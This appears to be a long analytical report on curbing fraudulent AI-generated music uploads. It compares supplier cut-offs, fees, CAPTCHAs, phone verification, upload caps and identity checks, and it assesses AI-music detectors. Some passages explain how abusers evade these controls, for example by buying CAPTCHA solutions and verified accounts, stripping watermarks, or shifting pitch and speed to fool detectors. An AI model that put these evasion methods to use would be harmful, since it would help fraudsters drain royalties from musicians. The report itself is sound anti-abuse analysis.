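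A settlement can change how the signing company behaves, but it sets no rule for other distributors. DistroKid could take the Believe case as a warning about cost, but the case did not establish what the company had to check. DistroKid's motion to dismiss could produce a ruling that other distributors would study, but one trial court's decision would not bind them.

### Whether distributors are a chokepoint

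*Keep Music Sound*, the campaign site that hosts the integrity initiative, puts distributors among the organisations with "the data and leverage" to prevent fraud. Distributors do have the data, because they know who opened an account, how many songs came from it and where the royalties went, while a streaming service sees each song as part of a very large delivery.

Few uploaders can avoid using a distributor, but they can easily switch between distributors, which weakens distribution as a chokepoint. Although DistroKid is very large, dozens of competitors offer the same service, and an uploader can replace a closed account for about the price of a meal. If only DistroKid became strict, many of its mass uploaders would probably move to TuneCore, Amuse or a smaller firm.

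Streaming services could push distributors to screen uploads more effectively by refusing deliveries from any that don't check identities and share data. This would work well against small distributors, because a service loses little by dropping them. The threat is hardly credible against DistroKid, because a service that dropped it would lose a third or more of its new releases and punish millions of musicians who had done nothing wrong. Fines are a more credible threat to a company of that size, provided that it can't pass them on to its customers. They would also need to cover impersonation, which the current fines for artificial streaming don't.

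## Cutting off hosts, carriers and AI generators

Closing an uploader's account achieves little when another distributor will open one the same day. Another approach is to cut off something the abuser needs earlier on, such as a web host, a phone carrier or the AI generator itself. In the profit equation, losing a supplier cuts N, the number of items, to zero until the abuser finds a replacement, and switching raises F, the fixed costs. Network companies tried this against email spam in 2008, and the US government tried it against robocalls in 2022. Record labels are now using a version of it against AI music generators.

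### McColo and the return of spam

McColo was a Californian web host whose customers included fake pharmacies, sites with child sexual abuse images and the operators of several botnets. The botnet operators kept their control servers there, which send instructions to infected computers. Clayton (2009) notes in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that complaints to the company had no effect. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists of spam sources, says in *Another one bytes the dust* that it had warned about McColo for several years.

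On 11 November 2008 Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, cut it off after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. Until then they had little reason to act, because McColo was a paying customer and the spam harmed other people.

Worldwide spam fell at once when six large botnets lost contact with their controllers. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam based on the company's email filtering service, put the drop at 70%. Spamhaus measured about 60%, while other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after blacklists had removed most of what botnets sent. Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support this, because emails rejected for having a blacklisted sender fell by more than spam as a whole.

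The computers stayed infected after McColo lost its connection. On 15 November McColo found a reseller to reconnect it, and its bots sent spam again for a few hours, until the network behind the reseller cancelled the link.

Spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). If it recovered at a steady pace, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam over four months. The operators of one botnet, Mega-D, needed about three weeks to set up new control servers, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*. Other botnets lost ground to rivals. Two months after the shutdown, according to eWeek, the botnet to watch was Cutwail, with 175,000 computers.

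The most detailed record comes from Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*. They studied Srizbi, which by one estimate had sent more than half of the world's spam, and identified its messages by an unusual pattern in how the infected computers opened connections. These are the monthly figures for one medium-sized company in Tokyo, with the last column calculated from the other two:

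| Month | All spam | From Srizbi | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 20.1 million | 7.5 million | 12.6 million |
| May 2008 | 25.1 million | 10.7 million | 14.4 million |
| June 2008 | 25.1 million | 11.3 million | 13.7 million |
| July 2008 | 17.6 million | 5.4 million | 12.1 million |
| January 2009 | 10.9 million | 0.6 million | 10.3 million |
| February 2009 | 11.6 million | 1.0 million | 10.7 million |
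| March 2009 | 13.5 million | 0.2 million | 13.3 million |

By March the other spammers were sending this company as much as they had the previous summer. Srizbi returned two weeks after the shutdown in a newer version, but it ran on fewer machines and never regained its former size. Microsoft may have helped by adding Srizbi to its free malware removal tool in February 2009. The company in Tokyo still received only about half its peak volume in early May, whereas spam at a Japanese research network was almost back to normal in April. Recovery therefore differed widely between recipients, which the worldwide average does not show.

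### Car-warranty robocalls

Americans used to receive huge numbers of recorded calls selling fake extended car warranties. US regulators blamed more than 8 billion of these calls since 2018 on an operation run by Roy Cox Jr and Aaron Michael Jones. Both men were already banned from telemarketing, Cox since 2013 and Jones since 2017.

In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, targeted the carriers instead, telling eight small ones to stop carrying the calls within 48 hours. It also authorised every other US carrier to refuse the traffic, and threatened permanent removal from its Robocall Mitigation Database for those that helped (FCC, 2022). Other carriers may not accept calls from a company missing from this database. The eight carriers didn't respond as required, according to the law firm site tlp.law, and on 21 July the FCC (2022) made refusal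 compulsory for all US carriers.

Robokiller, which sells a call-blocking app, estimated that warranty calls fell from nearly 1 billion in June to 7 million in September, and were at 12 million in October. Calls fell 43% in July and another 40% in August, which would still leave about 340 million that month. The collapse came in September, when the compulsory order had been in force for more than a month. The Ohio attorney general was also suing the operation, so the blocking may not explain the whole decline. But bans on the two men had failed for years, and the calls nearly stopped within three months of the action against carriers.

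Robokiller's estimate covers only warranty calls. If the same callers had switched to selling fake loans, they would have dropped out of the count while calling as often as before. Warranty calls made up 13% to 17% of all robocalls in the first half of 2022, so other robocalls would have had to grow by only 15% to 20% to replace them. That rise would be easy to miss because monthly robocall totals also change for other reasons.

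### Substitutes and the speed of switching

The two cases differ less than they first appear to, because Google measured spam from everyone, while Robokiller measured calls that came mainly from one operation. Srizbi's own spam to the company in Tokyo was 97% lower in March 2009 than its average for the previous April to July, almost as large a fall as the 99% drop in warranty calls after three months. Both big operations shrank and stayed small, and the benefit to the public depended on how quickly others filled the gap.

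Spammers could fill it quickly because a control server is an ordinary computer that any host in any country can provide. Many of McColo's control servers had moved there from Atrivo, another American host that had gone offline weeks earlier, and some were already being moved to Russia. Two companies had cut McColo off, but nobody had told other hosts to refuse its customers.

A robocaller has fewer options because every call to an American phone has to enter the US network through a carrier, and one regulator can give orders to all carriers. A carrier that keeps a scammer as a customer also risks losing the ability to connect anyone's calls, which would cost it far more than the scammer pays. But carriers can refuse only traffic they can link to the operation, so a caller with a new company name and new numbers may get through for a while.

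Switching also gets faster with practice. Later shutdowns of hosts bought less time, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010):

| Cut off | What the abusers lost | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Control servers of six botnets | About four months |
| 3FN, 2009 | A web host | Under a month |
| Real Host, 2009 | A web host | Two days |
| Warranty callers, 2022 | Access to all US carriers | Calls still at about 1% of their June level in October |

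3FN and Real Host may have mattered less to spammers than McColo did, which would have made them easier to replace. Botnet operators had also learned from McColo. Bradley Anstis of the security company M86 told eWeek that they began to build domain names into their malware instead of fixed numerical addresses. An operator can point a domain name at a new server, whereas malware with a fixed address keeps trying to contact the old one. Google suspected that some operators were also running their botnets below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host.

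Security companies and police then shifted their focus from hosts to the botnets. They crippled Mega-D in late 2009 and several others in early 2010. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lose a botnet "buy, rent, or deploy another".

### Download limits at Udio and Suno

The suppliers of AI music are generators such as Suno and Udio. The three major labels sued both companies for copyright infringement in June 2024, and some of the settlements restrict what users can take out of the service.

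Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and agreed to keep its users' songs inside a "walled garden" (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*). People can make and play songs there but not download them. After users objected, Udio allowed downloads for 48 hours, then permanently ended them (RouteNote, *Udio stops user downloads after UMG deal*). Downloads were still blocked in August 2026.

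Suno kept downloads but agreed to limit them when it settled with Warner in November 2025. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 10 August, set the limits and a start date of 3 September. Free users would get seven downloads in total, for personal use only. Pro and Premier subscribers, who had no limit before, would get 20 and 60 a month respectively. Downloads of songs made before September would also count towards the limits. Suno said it wanted to make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in August, and have since asked for DistroKid's data on AI songs for the case.

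Pro costs $8 to $10 a month and Premier $24 to $30, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. A subscriber who uses every allowed download therefore pays 40 to 50 cents per song on either plan, compared with 1.5 cents in the earlier break-even example. At 50 cents, an uploader with 10,000 songs would need about 168 plays per song to break even, instead of six.

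Like the one-dollar fee in that example, this would hurt people who hope for real listeners but do little to a fraudster like Michael Smith. A medium-sized account could also afford it. Chill Flow Radio, one of the accounts in Universal's suit against DistroKid, released 1,901 tracks in a year. It would need three Premier subscriptions, which would cost $1,080 a year instead of $360.

The limits also have gaps. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* confirms that Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software, an exemption meant to protect professional users. Anyone can also buy extra downloads. The price of those extras will matter more than the cap of 60, since a cap with cheap top-ups amounts to a small fee per song.

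Uploaders can also record a song while it plays. Suno's new terms forbid this. The company reserves the right to add a watermark showing whether a download was permitted, but it hasn't explained how it would catch people who record. At three minutes a song, one computer could record 10,000 songs in three weeks.

### Uploads after the limits

Udio's closure had no visible effect on uploads. AI tracks made up 28% of deliveries to Deezer in September 2025, according to Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). The share was 34% two weeks after Udio's settlement (Deezer, 2025), and it kept rising until the summer. This is a weak test of download bans, though. Suno made 94% of the AI tracks that Tidal tagged, so Udio's share was probably too small for its loss to be noticeable amid such fast growth. Udio users could also switch to Suno, which had no download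 limit at the time.

Suno's limits ought to be a better test. Deezer's daily count peaked at 90,000 in June, before the limits, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Wendel reported almost the same number 40 days after the limits' start date, and Tidal's peak came later still, in early November.

There's no sign of a fall so far, but it's too early to call the limits a failure. Deezer's October figure is so close to the summer one that the company may have reused it. Uploaders also had more than three weeks' notice to download their libraries, and could still be uploading those tracks.

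Even well-enforced limits might not reduce the total much. If Suno's share of uploads is the same on Deezer as on Tidal, about 42,000 Premier subscribers using their full allowance could supply all the Suno tracks uploaded to Deezer. The limits restrict large accounts but leave plenty of room for hobbyists. Deezer could help settle this by publishing its daily counts by generator, since its detector already recognises the output of Suno and Udio.

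### Models that nobody can switch off

The limits work only if uploaders keep using Suno. Some developers release open models, which anyone can copy and run. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno would retire its old models when its new ones launched in September. Suno could do this because the old models ran on its own servers. The developer of an open model can't recall the copies, count downloads or close accounts, and a user who knows how can remove any watermarking step.

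Open models also limit how much supplier controls can cost an uploader. Suppose a suitable computer rents for $1 an hour and makes a song a minute. Each song would then cost 1.7 cents, about what Suno charged before the limits, and one machine would make 10,000 songs in a week. If those assumptions are roughly right, an uploader charged 50 cents a song would recover the cost of switching to an open model after a few hundred songs, even if they paid someone to set it up.

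Open models may sound worse than Suno's, but that matters only to uploaders who want human listeners. Fraudsters who use bots to stream their tracks therefore lose the least by switching. Suno's dominance on Tidal suggests that most uploaders have not needed an alternative so far, unless the detector is missing tracks made with other generators.

### What a cut-off can achieve

Cutting off a supplier can have a lasting effect if all the other suppliers must also refuse the abusers and the abusers can't supply themselves. The FCC's order came close to meeting these conditions for phone calls, but no shutdown of a host or botnet did. Music generators meet neither condition, because agreements with two companies don't bind the others and uploaders can use open models without going through a company.

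A temporary cut-off can still help if someone uses the time. Microsoft's removal tool reached Srizbi while the botnet was small, which may be why it stayed small. But Spamhaus expected the McColo shutdown to disrupt police investigations of McColo's customers and to push spammers into infecting more computers.

If Suno closes the gaps in its limits, they should work best on casual uploaders who would give up rather than learn to run a model themselves. These people add a lot of songs to the catalogue, but they probably take much less from the royalty pool than the fraudsters who would switch to running their own models.

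## Fees, upload limits and identity checks

Open models may give uploaders an unlimited supply of AI songs, but every song still has to enter a catalogue through an account. The company that runs the accounts can charge for each item, limit the items per account, or make accounts harder to open. A fee raises c, the cost per item in the profit equation. A limit lowers N, the number of items, only if a second account is hard to get. If an account costs A and carries k items before it reaches its limit or the company closes it, each item costs the uploader an extra A ÷ k.

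Fees, upload limits and identity checks also burden honest users, so a good control should be barely noticeable to them but prohibitive for a bulk uploader. In the 1990s and 2000s, computer scientists tried to design a charge that would do this for email.

### Paying for email with computing time

In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a "moderately hard" problem before delivering a message. Someone who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

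Hashcash, the best-known version, uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together, changing the number until the result starts with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Each solution contains one recipient's address, so a spammer can't reuse it for other people.

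Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated that each puzzle had to take 43 seconds to keep a spammer's machine below 2,000 emails a day. The machine cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want another $1 in profit. Spammers were charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return if spam became scarce. At 0.1 cents, 2,000 emails would earn the $2. Laurie and Clayton also estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

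They then supposed that spammers used hijacked computers, as many already did. These spammers would pay nothing for computing time, so the puzzle could limit only how much each machine sent. If spammers controlled a million machines, the puzzle would have to limit each one to 250 emails a day to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email.

| Where spammers get their machines | Most emails per machine per day | Time per puzzle | Limit compared with average legitimate use |
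|---|---|---|---|
| They buy them | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 33 times, or 8 times if spammers buy faster machines |
| They hijack a million | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 times |

A limit of four or eight times the average would block some honest people, because they send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton checked a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The puzzles would have prevented roughly 0.6% to 1.6% of them from sending some of their email that day. Between 5% and 13% sent more in an hour than the puzzles would have allowed. The hourly figures were worse because a spammer's computer can work all night, while many people switch theirs on shortly before they write. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between honest and abusive use for the scheme to be plausible.

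Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable, according to a post on CircleID, a website about internet policy. The post also describes a proposal by the researchers Camp and Liu to combine the puzzles with a record of each computer's past behavior. That might spare honest senders, but a mail service with such records could also use them without the puzzles.

A per-item charge suits songs better than it did email. Lofi Chill, one of the accounts in Universal's suit against DistroKid, released about 4,560 tracks in a year. A fee of $1 a song would have cost it about $4,560, while a musician who puts out ten songs a year would pay $10. An uploader couldn't reduce the total by opening more accounts or pay a cash fee with a hijacked computer, though some might use stolen cards. Distributors that charge a flat annual fee have given up this advantage.

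### What a human check costs

Many websites ask new users to prove they are human by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as reading distorted letters. The check is supposed to take an honest visitor a few seconds and stop a program altogether. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied companies that sold CAPTCHA solutions by buying from eight of them over several months and signing up as workers.

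Spammers paid services whose workers solved CAPTCHAs for them. The spammer's software sent the image to the service, a worker typed the answer, and the software entered it on the website. The median answer took 14 seconds, and at seven of the eight services tested, roughly 86% to 90% of answers were right. The services charged $1 to $20 per 1,000 solutions. Workers earned up to $10 per 1,000 in 2007, but by 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents and some got 50 cents. When Motoyama and colleagues sent the workers a CAPTCHA that asked for the current time, 78% of the usable answers matched the time in China.

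Software was then a poor substitute for hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs, because websites changed the puzzles before programmers could recover the cost of breaking them. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than paying people 50 cents per 1,000 solutions. AI can now read distorted text easily, so the price of a solution has probably fallen since.

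Motoyama and colleagues still thought that CAPTCHAs were useful as a small charge on spammers. The Storm study estimated that a pharmacy email earned about 0.001 cents, so they calculated that a spammer would have to send about 100 messages from a new account to recover the 0.1 cents spent on solving a CAPTCHA. If the email provider closed the account before then, the spammer lost money. They warned that the earnings estimate came from a single study. But the reasoning applies to any check at sign-up, since the faster a company closes bad accounts, the smaller k becomes and the more each item costs. With a $25 distributor subscription and 0.3 cents a play, an uploader needs about 8,300 paid plays to recover the fee.

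The CAPTCHA market also weakens the case for controls that take up a person's time. In the break-even example for 10,000 songs, one minute of work per song at $15 an hour added $2,500 to the uploader's costs. A CAPTCHA on every song would add only $10 at the 2010 price, because the uploader can hire the lowest-priced workers anywhere in the world to solve them. A check is expensive only if it requires something a stranger can't supply, such as the uploader's own face or signature.

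### Phone numbers

Phone verification was supposed to make bulk account creation harder. A website texts a code that the user must enter before the account opens. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied the black market for Google accounts that had passed this check. They tracked the prices of 14 sellers, bought accounts from some of them, and examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

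Phone verification raised the price of accounts. For 1,000 accounts, sellers charged $5 to $8 for ordinary Mail.ru or Yahoo accounts but $85 to $500 for phone-verified Google accounts. Every account the researchers bought in their first round worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

Then the price of the Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%, because sellers had found a way to get phone numbers for almost nothing. Some free apps gave a new internet phone number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. A seller could use each number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's own phone service, and each of those could verify five Google accounts, so one CAPTCHA could produce 25 accounts. Between October and January, this method accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

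In January 2014 Google blocked the phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited every other known internet phone number, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to verifying one account each. The price of accounts rose by roughly half, back to its earlier level. Of the 2,478 more accounts that the researchers bought in April, 12% had used numbers from Bandwidth.com, the main source of internet numbers, compared with 80% before. But sellers could still deliver accounts, partly by using internet phone services that Google had not seen before.

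*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) treats the price of these accounts as a measure of how well defences were working. A falling price can alert a company to a gap before its own detectors do. A higher price doesn't show how many fewer accounts buyers used, though, and Thomas and colleagues don't estimate that.

Google could be strict with Bandwidth.com because only 41% of the registrations from its numbers were legitimate. For the other large sources, the figure was between 91% and 99%. If Google had blocked a phone company whose registrations were 98% legitimate, it would have blocked 49 legitimate registrations for each abusive one. Limiting each number to one account is gentler, though it can still block families who share a phone.

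There is still a market for getting accounts past text-message checks. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published by the University of Cambridge in December 2025, introduces an index of sellers' prices. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and people have to show photo identification to buy them. The worldwide average for an Amazon account was 12 cents.

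Phone numbers sold for verifying fake accounts don't always work. When Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Numbers from physical SIM cards worked better than virtual ones, which platforms have learned to recognise.

At 12 cents each, text-message checks on Smith's 10,000 bot accounts would have cost $1,200. At the Japanese price they would have cost about $49,000, less than half of what he was making each month in 2019. He could have avoided the Japanese price unless the service accepted only Japanese numbers. Fake accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram cost about $1 because users can see which country a number comes from, so sellers have to supply numbers from the right country. Listeners can't see an uploader's phone number, so they give uploaders no such reason to buy numbers from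 a particular country.

National rules on SIM cards have the same problem. Russia banned registering accounts for other people, and by September 2025 sellers had withdrawn their Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. The United Kingdom has passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of phones and SIM cards that receive the codes. The law may raise the price of British numbers, but it can't reach farms abroad.

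### Google and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

Email providers have since tried identifying bulk senders instead of charging them. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their email by publishing technical records that let Gmail confirm which domain a message came from. They also had to offer one-click unsubscribing, process requests within two days, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below a set limit. Yahoo backed the changes.

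A competent sender can set up email authentication with almost no money or effort. It helps because a sender who has to use a real domain name builds up a record under that name, and Gmail can refuse the domain's email if too many people complain. A spammer can register another domain, but it starts without a good record.

The 5,000-message threshold also avoids much of the problem that Laurie and Clayton found. It is more than 80 times the 60 emails a day that they estimated for an average computer, so very few private individuals will reach it. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so a legitimate company can't easily refuse the rules and stop emailing them.

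The number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 65%, and there were 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, according to Google figures cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication. An earlier, weaker Google rule requiring some form of authentication from all senders had already cut such messages by 75%, Kumaran reported. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2023, so the 265 billion drop equals less than 18 days of blocked email.

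These figures mostly measure compliance. Some of the missing messages were probably forgeries, and others were newsletters whose senders fixed their settings and kept sending. Spammers can authenticate too, and Cloudflare, which sells email security, found that 89% of unwanted messages had passed the authentication checks. Google reported that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but it credited new security features in general, not the sender rules alone.

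Since November 2025, Gmail has been rejecting more of the messages that break its sender rules, some temporarily and some permanently, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

A streaming service could write similar rules for distributors, or a distributor could write them for its largest accounts. Customers who upload more than, say, 100 songs a year would have to prove who they are and keep their rates of fake plays and complaints below a limit. Musicians who release an album a year would not be affected. The main difficulty would be stopping large uploaders from spreading their songs across many small accounts under different names.

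### Limits on the number of uploads

In September 2023, Amazon cut the number of new titles that an account on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, could create to three a day, and said that very few publishers would be affected. That still allows 1,095 books a year, hundreds of times what most authors could write, so the limit rarely affects honest authors but leaves plenty of room for abuse. An uploader with 10,000 AI-written books would need about nine years to publish them with one account, but less than a year with ten.

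Amazon's terms allow each person only one account, so how well its upload limit works depends on whether Amazon can detect people who open more. Amazon doesn't appear to have published the number of new titles before and after it introduced the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit reduced uploads much.

The price of an extra account therefore matters as much as the size of the limit. The table applies the A ÷ k formula to 10,000 songs, first with a $25 subscription for each account and then with free accounts that need only a 12-cent text-message check:

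| Songs allowed per account | Accounts needed | Extra cost per song, $25 accounts | Extra cost per song, free accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.25 cents | almost nothing |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 cents | 0.01 cents |
| 100 | 100 | 25 cents | 0.12 cents |
| 20 | 500 | $1.25 | 0.6 cents |

With free accounts, even a very tight upload limit adds less to the uploader's cost per song than the 1.5 cents spent generating it. With $25 accounts, a limit of 100 songs per account works like a fee of 25 cents a song, which takes about 83 plays to recover. A musician who releases ten songs pays nothing extra. Distributors already charge for accounts, so they could make a limit work better than a free platform such as YouTube could. Running 100 accounts also takes effort, and accounts that share a computer, a bank account or a style of cover art are easier to catch.

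How much a limit reduces total uploads depends on who the uploaders are. Suppose again that 12 million AI tracks a year reach DistroKid from either 6,000 accounts with 2,000 tracks each or 600,000 hobbyists with 20 each. If nobody opened extra accounts, a limit of 100 songs would cut uploads by 95% in the first case and not at all in the second.

The scientific archive arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, may be closer to the second case. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to arXiv's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions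 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That is a rise of 4.4% in a month. Doubling in two years is about 3% a month, so there was no sign that growth had slowed. A single month is weak evidence, and the number might have been higher without the limit. But the result is not surprising, because a limit per person does nothing about growth in the number of people. Even if every submitter had used the full allowance, 42,152 papers would have needed more than 21,000 people. Papers also often have several authors, so a group that wants to post six in a month can have three members submit two each.

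The limit may still help in a way the total doesn't reflect. If a few people had been submitting dozens of papers each, it spares moderators that work and gives everyone else a fairer share of their time. It disadvantages unusually productive researchers and anyone who submits for a large group.

arXiv has some advantages over a music distributor. Its contributors want credit under their own names, so few of them would gain by submitting under false ones. A mass uploader doesn't care whose name is on the account as long as the money arrives.

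### Checking who the uploader is

Stricter identity checks, which the Music Fights Fraud Alliance recommends to distributors, would make an account cost far more than a text message. But people already sell accounts that have passed some checks. *SecuritySnack*, a survey by the internet security company DomainTools, describes a shop that sells accounts on 11 platforms, including YouTube and PayPal, for $2.10 to $40 each. If someone bought a distributor account from such a shop for $40 and uploaded 2,000 songs before it was closed, the check would add 2 cents to the cost of each song.

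Smith got debit cards in false names even though financial companies generally have to check their customers' identities, and distributors would probably be no better at checking. The checks might still have deterred someone with less at stake, and they leave records that help investigators.

Identity checks also burden honest users. Some musicians have no suitable documents, and others don't want to give theirs to a company that might lose them. A writer who uses a pen name can still prove her identity to Amazon, if she trusts Amazon to keep it private.

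### Taiwan's rule for advertisers

Taiwan passed an anti-fraud act in 2024 that requires large online advertising platforms to verify who places and pays for advertisements, and allows the government to fine platforms that don't comply. Meta, which had declined to pay about $2 billion to verify all its advertisers, introduced the checks in Taiwan. In its series on Meta's internal documents, Reuters reported that scam advertisements there then fell sharply, but that many of the blocked ones were shown to people in other countries instead.

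Identity checks suit advertising better than music. An advertiser who is caught loses the money already spent and has to pass the check again before reaching anyone else in Taiwan, while someone who uploads music for free has little to lose. The fines also gave Meta a reason to check properly, which it doesn't have where the law makes checks optional.

But the fall in Taiwan overstates the global benefit, because some scammers move to countries without the rule and take money from people there instead. They presumably earn somewhat less after moving, since scammers are likely to prefer the most profitable victims. As more countries adopt the rule, scammers have fewer places to advertise, and platforms have a weaker case for resisting the rule in the remaining countries.

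A country would find it harder to copy this for songs. An advertising platform knows which country each advertisement will appear in, so Taiwan could protect its own residents by regulating what they see. But distributors can deliver songs worldwide, so if Taiwan required its own distributors to check identities, uploaders could use a foreign one and still reach Taiwanese listeners. Taiwan would have to require streaming services to accept songs only from distributors that carry out the checks.

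## Detecting, labelling and removing AI content

A company that can't identify an uploader may still be able to tell how a song or video was made. It can run a classifier, which is software trained to recognise the output of AI generators, look for a watermark or record that the generator added to the file, or ask the uploader.

### How each method works

Classifiers detect traces that generators leave behind. Many music generators first produce a compressed version of a track, then expand it into sound. The expansion repeats one operation at fixed intervals, which leaves faint, evenly spaced peaks in the sound's frequency spectrum. Researchers at Deezer published a method that measures these peaks and converts them into a probability that a track is AI-generated. Other classifiers learn to tell AI-generated tracks from others using thousands of labelled examples, so their makers don't always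 know which features they respond to.

A watermark is a pattern that the generator hides in the sound or picture, such as Google's SynthID. Watermark detectors seldom flag human work by mistake. Suppose a detector reads 32 bits from a recording and compares them with the generator's key. If a human recording gives random bits, all 32 will match about once in 4.3 billion recordings. Editing damages some of a watermark's bits, so a practical detector has to allow some mismatches. If it allows up to four, the chance of a false match rises to about one in 104,000, and a scan of 100 million human tracks would wrongly flag about 970.

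Provenance data is a signed record of how a file was made, attached to the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft, introduced a framework for such records in 2021, according to Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* Anyone can remove the record by copying the sound or picture into a new file.

Watermarks and provenance data need the generator's developer to cooperate, and people who run open models can leave them out, so a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the work. But if Suno marked everything it made and let streaming services read the mark, the services could identify most of today's AI uploads with very few mistakes, at least until uploaders learned to damage the mark.

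Asking uploaders to disclose AI use is cheap, and it can cover songs that a person made with some help from AI, which are hard to classify with software. But people lie or disagree about what counts. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) describes a study that classed nearly 40% of new music as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Submitters had declared about a third of those tracks, or about 13% of all new releases, to be human-made, though the study may have misclassified some of them.

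### How accurate music detectors are

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, tested 11 detectors on human music and on songs from ten generators, including Suno and Udio. They trained nine of the detectors and paid for access to two commercial ones. They also tested the detectors on edited AI songs and unfamiliar music. The table shows the share of tracks that three detectors got wrong. ResNet18, a neural network that analyses an image of the sound, was one of the two most accurate detectors in the main test. A dash marks a test with no result for Ircam Amplify, whose detector Tidal uses.

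| Test | Deezer's published method | ResNet18 | Ircam Amplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tracks flagged as AI | 2.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| AI tracks missed | 2.8% | 0.0% | 28.9% |
| AI tracks missed after conversion to MP3 | 12.3% | 0.9% | 63.6% |
| AI tracks missed after a change of pitch and speed | 93.6% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Tracks from Google's Lyria missed, with Lyria left out of training | 97.3% | 0.0% | – |
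| Human music from before 2010 flagged as AI | 5.6% | 71.6% | – |

ResNet18 is nearly perfect except on old recordings from a different archive, most of which it labels as AI, probably because it learned quirks of its training collection along with signs of AI. Deezer's method works much better on old music because it looks for one specific trace, but an uploader can hide that trace by shifting the pitch by a semitone or two and changing the speed by 10%. The detector Deezer actually uses may be better than the published version.

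Ircam Amplify claims a false positive rate below 0.02%, and the 9% in this test is at least 450 times that. The test may have been harder than Tidal's use of the detector. The researchers generally used ten-second excerpts and counted a track as AI if the detector's score was above 50%, while a streaming service can analyse whole songs and require a higher score.

Tidal's own figures also suggest that its error rate is below 9%. If Tidal has scanned its whole catalogue of about 430 million tracks, a 9% error rate would have wrongly tagged at least 36 million human-made tracks, but it has tagged only 27 million tracks in total. In that case the error rate can't be above about 6%, and it is presumably far lower, since a 6% rate would require every tagged track to be human-made.

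Ircam Amplify's detector caught all 250 Suno songs in the test but missed 30% of those from Udio, 79% from Lyria and 93% from Riffusion, an open model. These gaps may inflate Suno's 94% share of the tracks Tidal tagged.

Detectors can also mistake edited human music for AI music. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI versions of 95 songs, collected from YouTube, with remixes, slowed-down copies and other edits made without AI. On songs it hadn't been trained on, a detector trained to separate the two groups averaged 81% accuracy across them when it judged whole uploads. When it judged ten-second clips, it mistook 28% of the edited ones for AI. The test had only 97 uploads, so the exact figures are uncertain. Remixes and sped-up copies are common on every platform, and a detector trained only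 on unedited originals may do worse.

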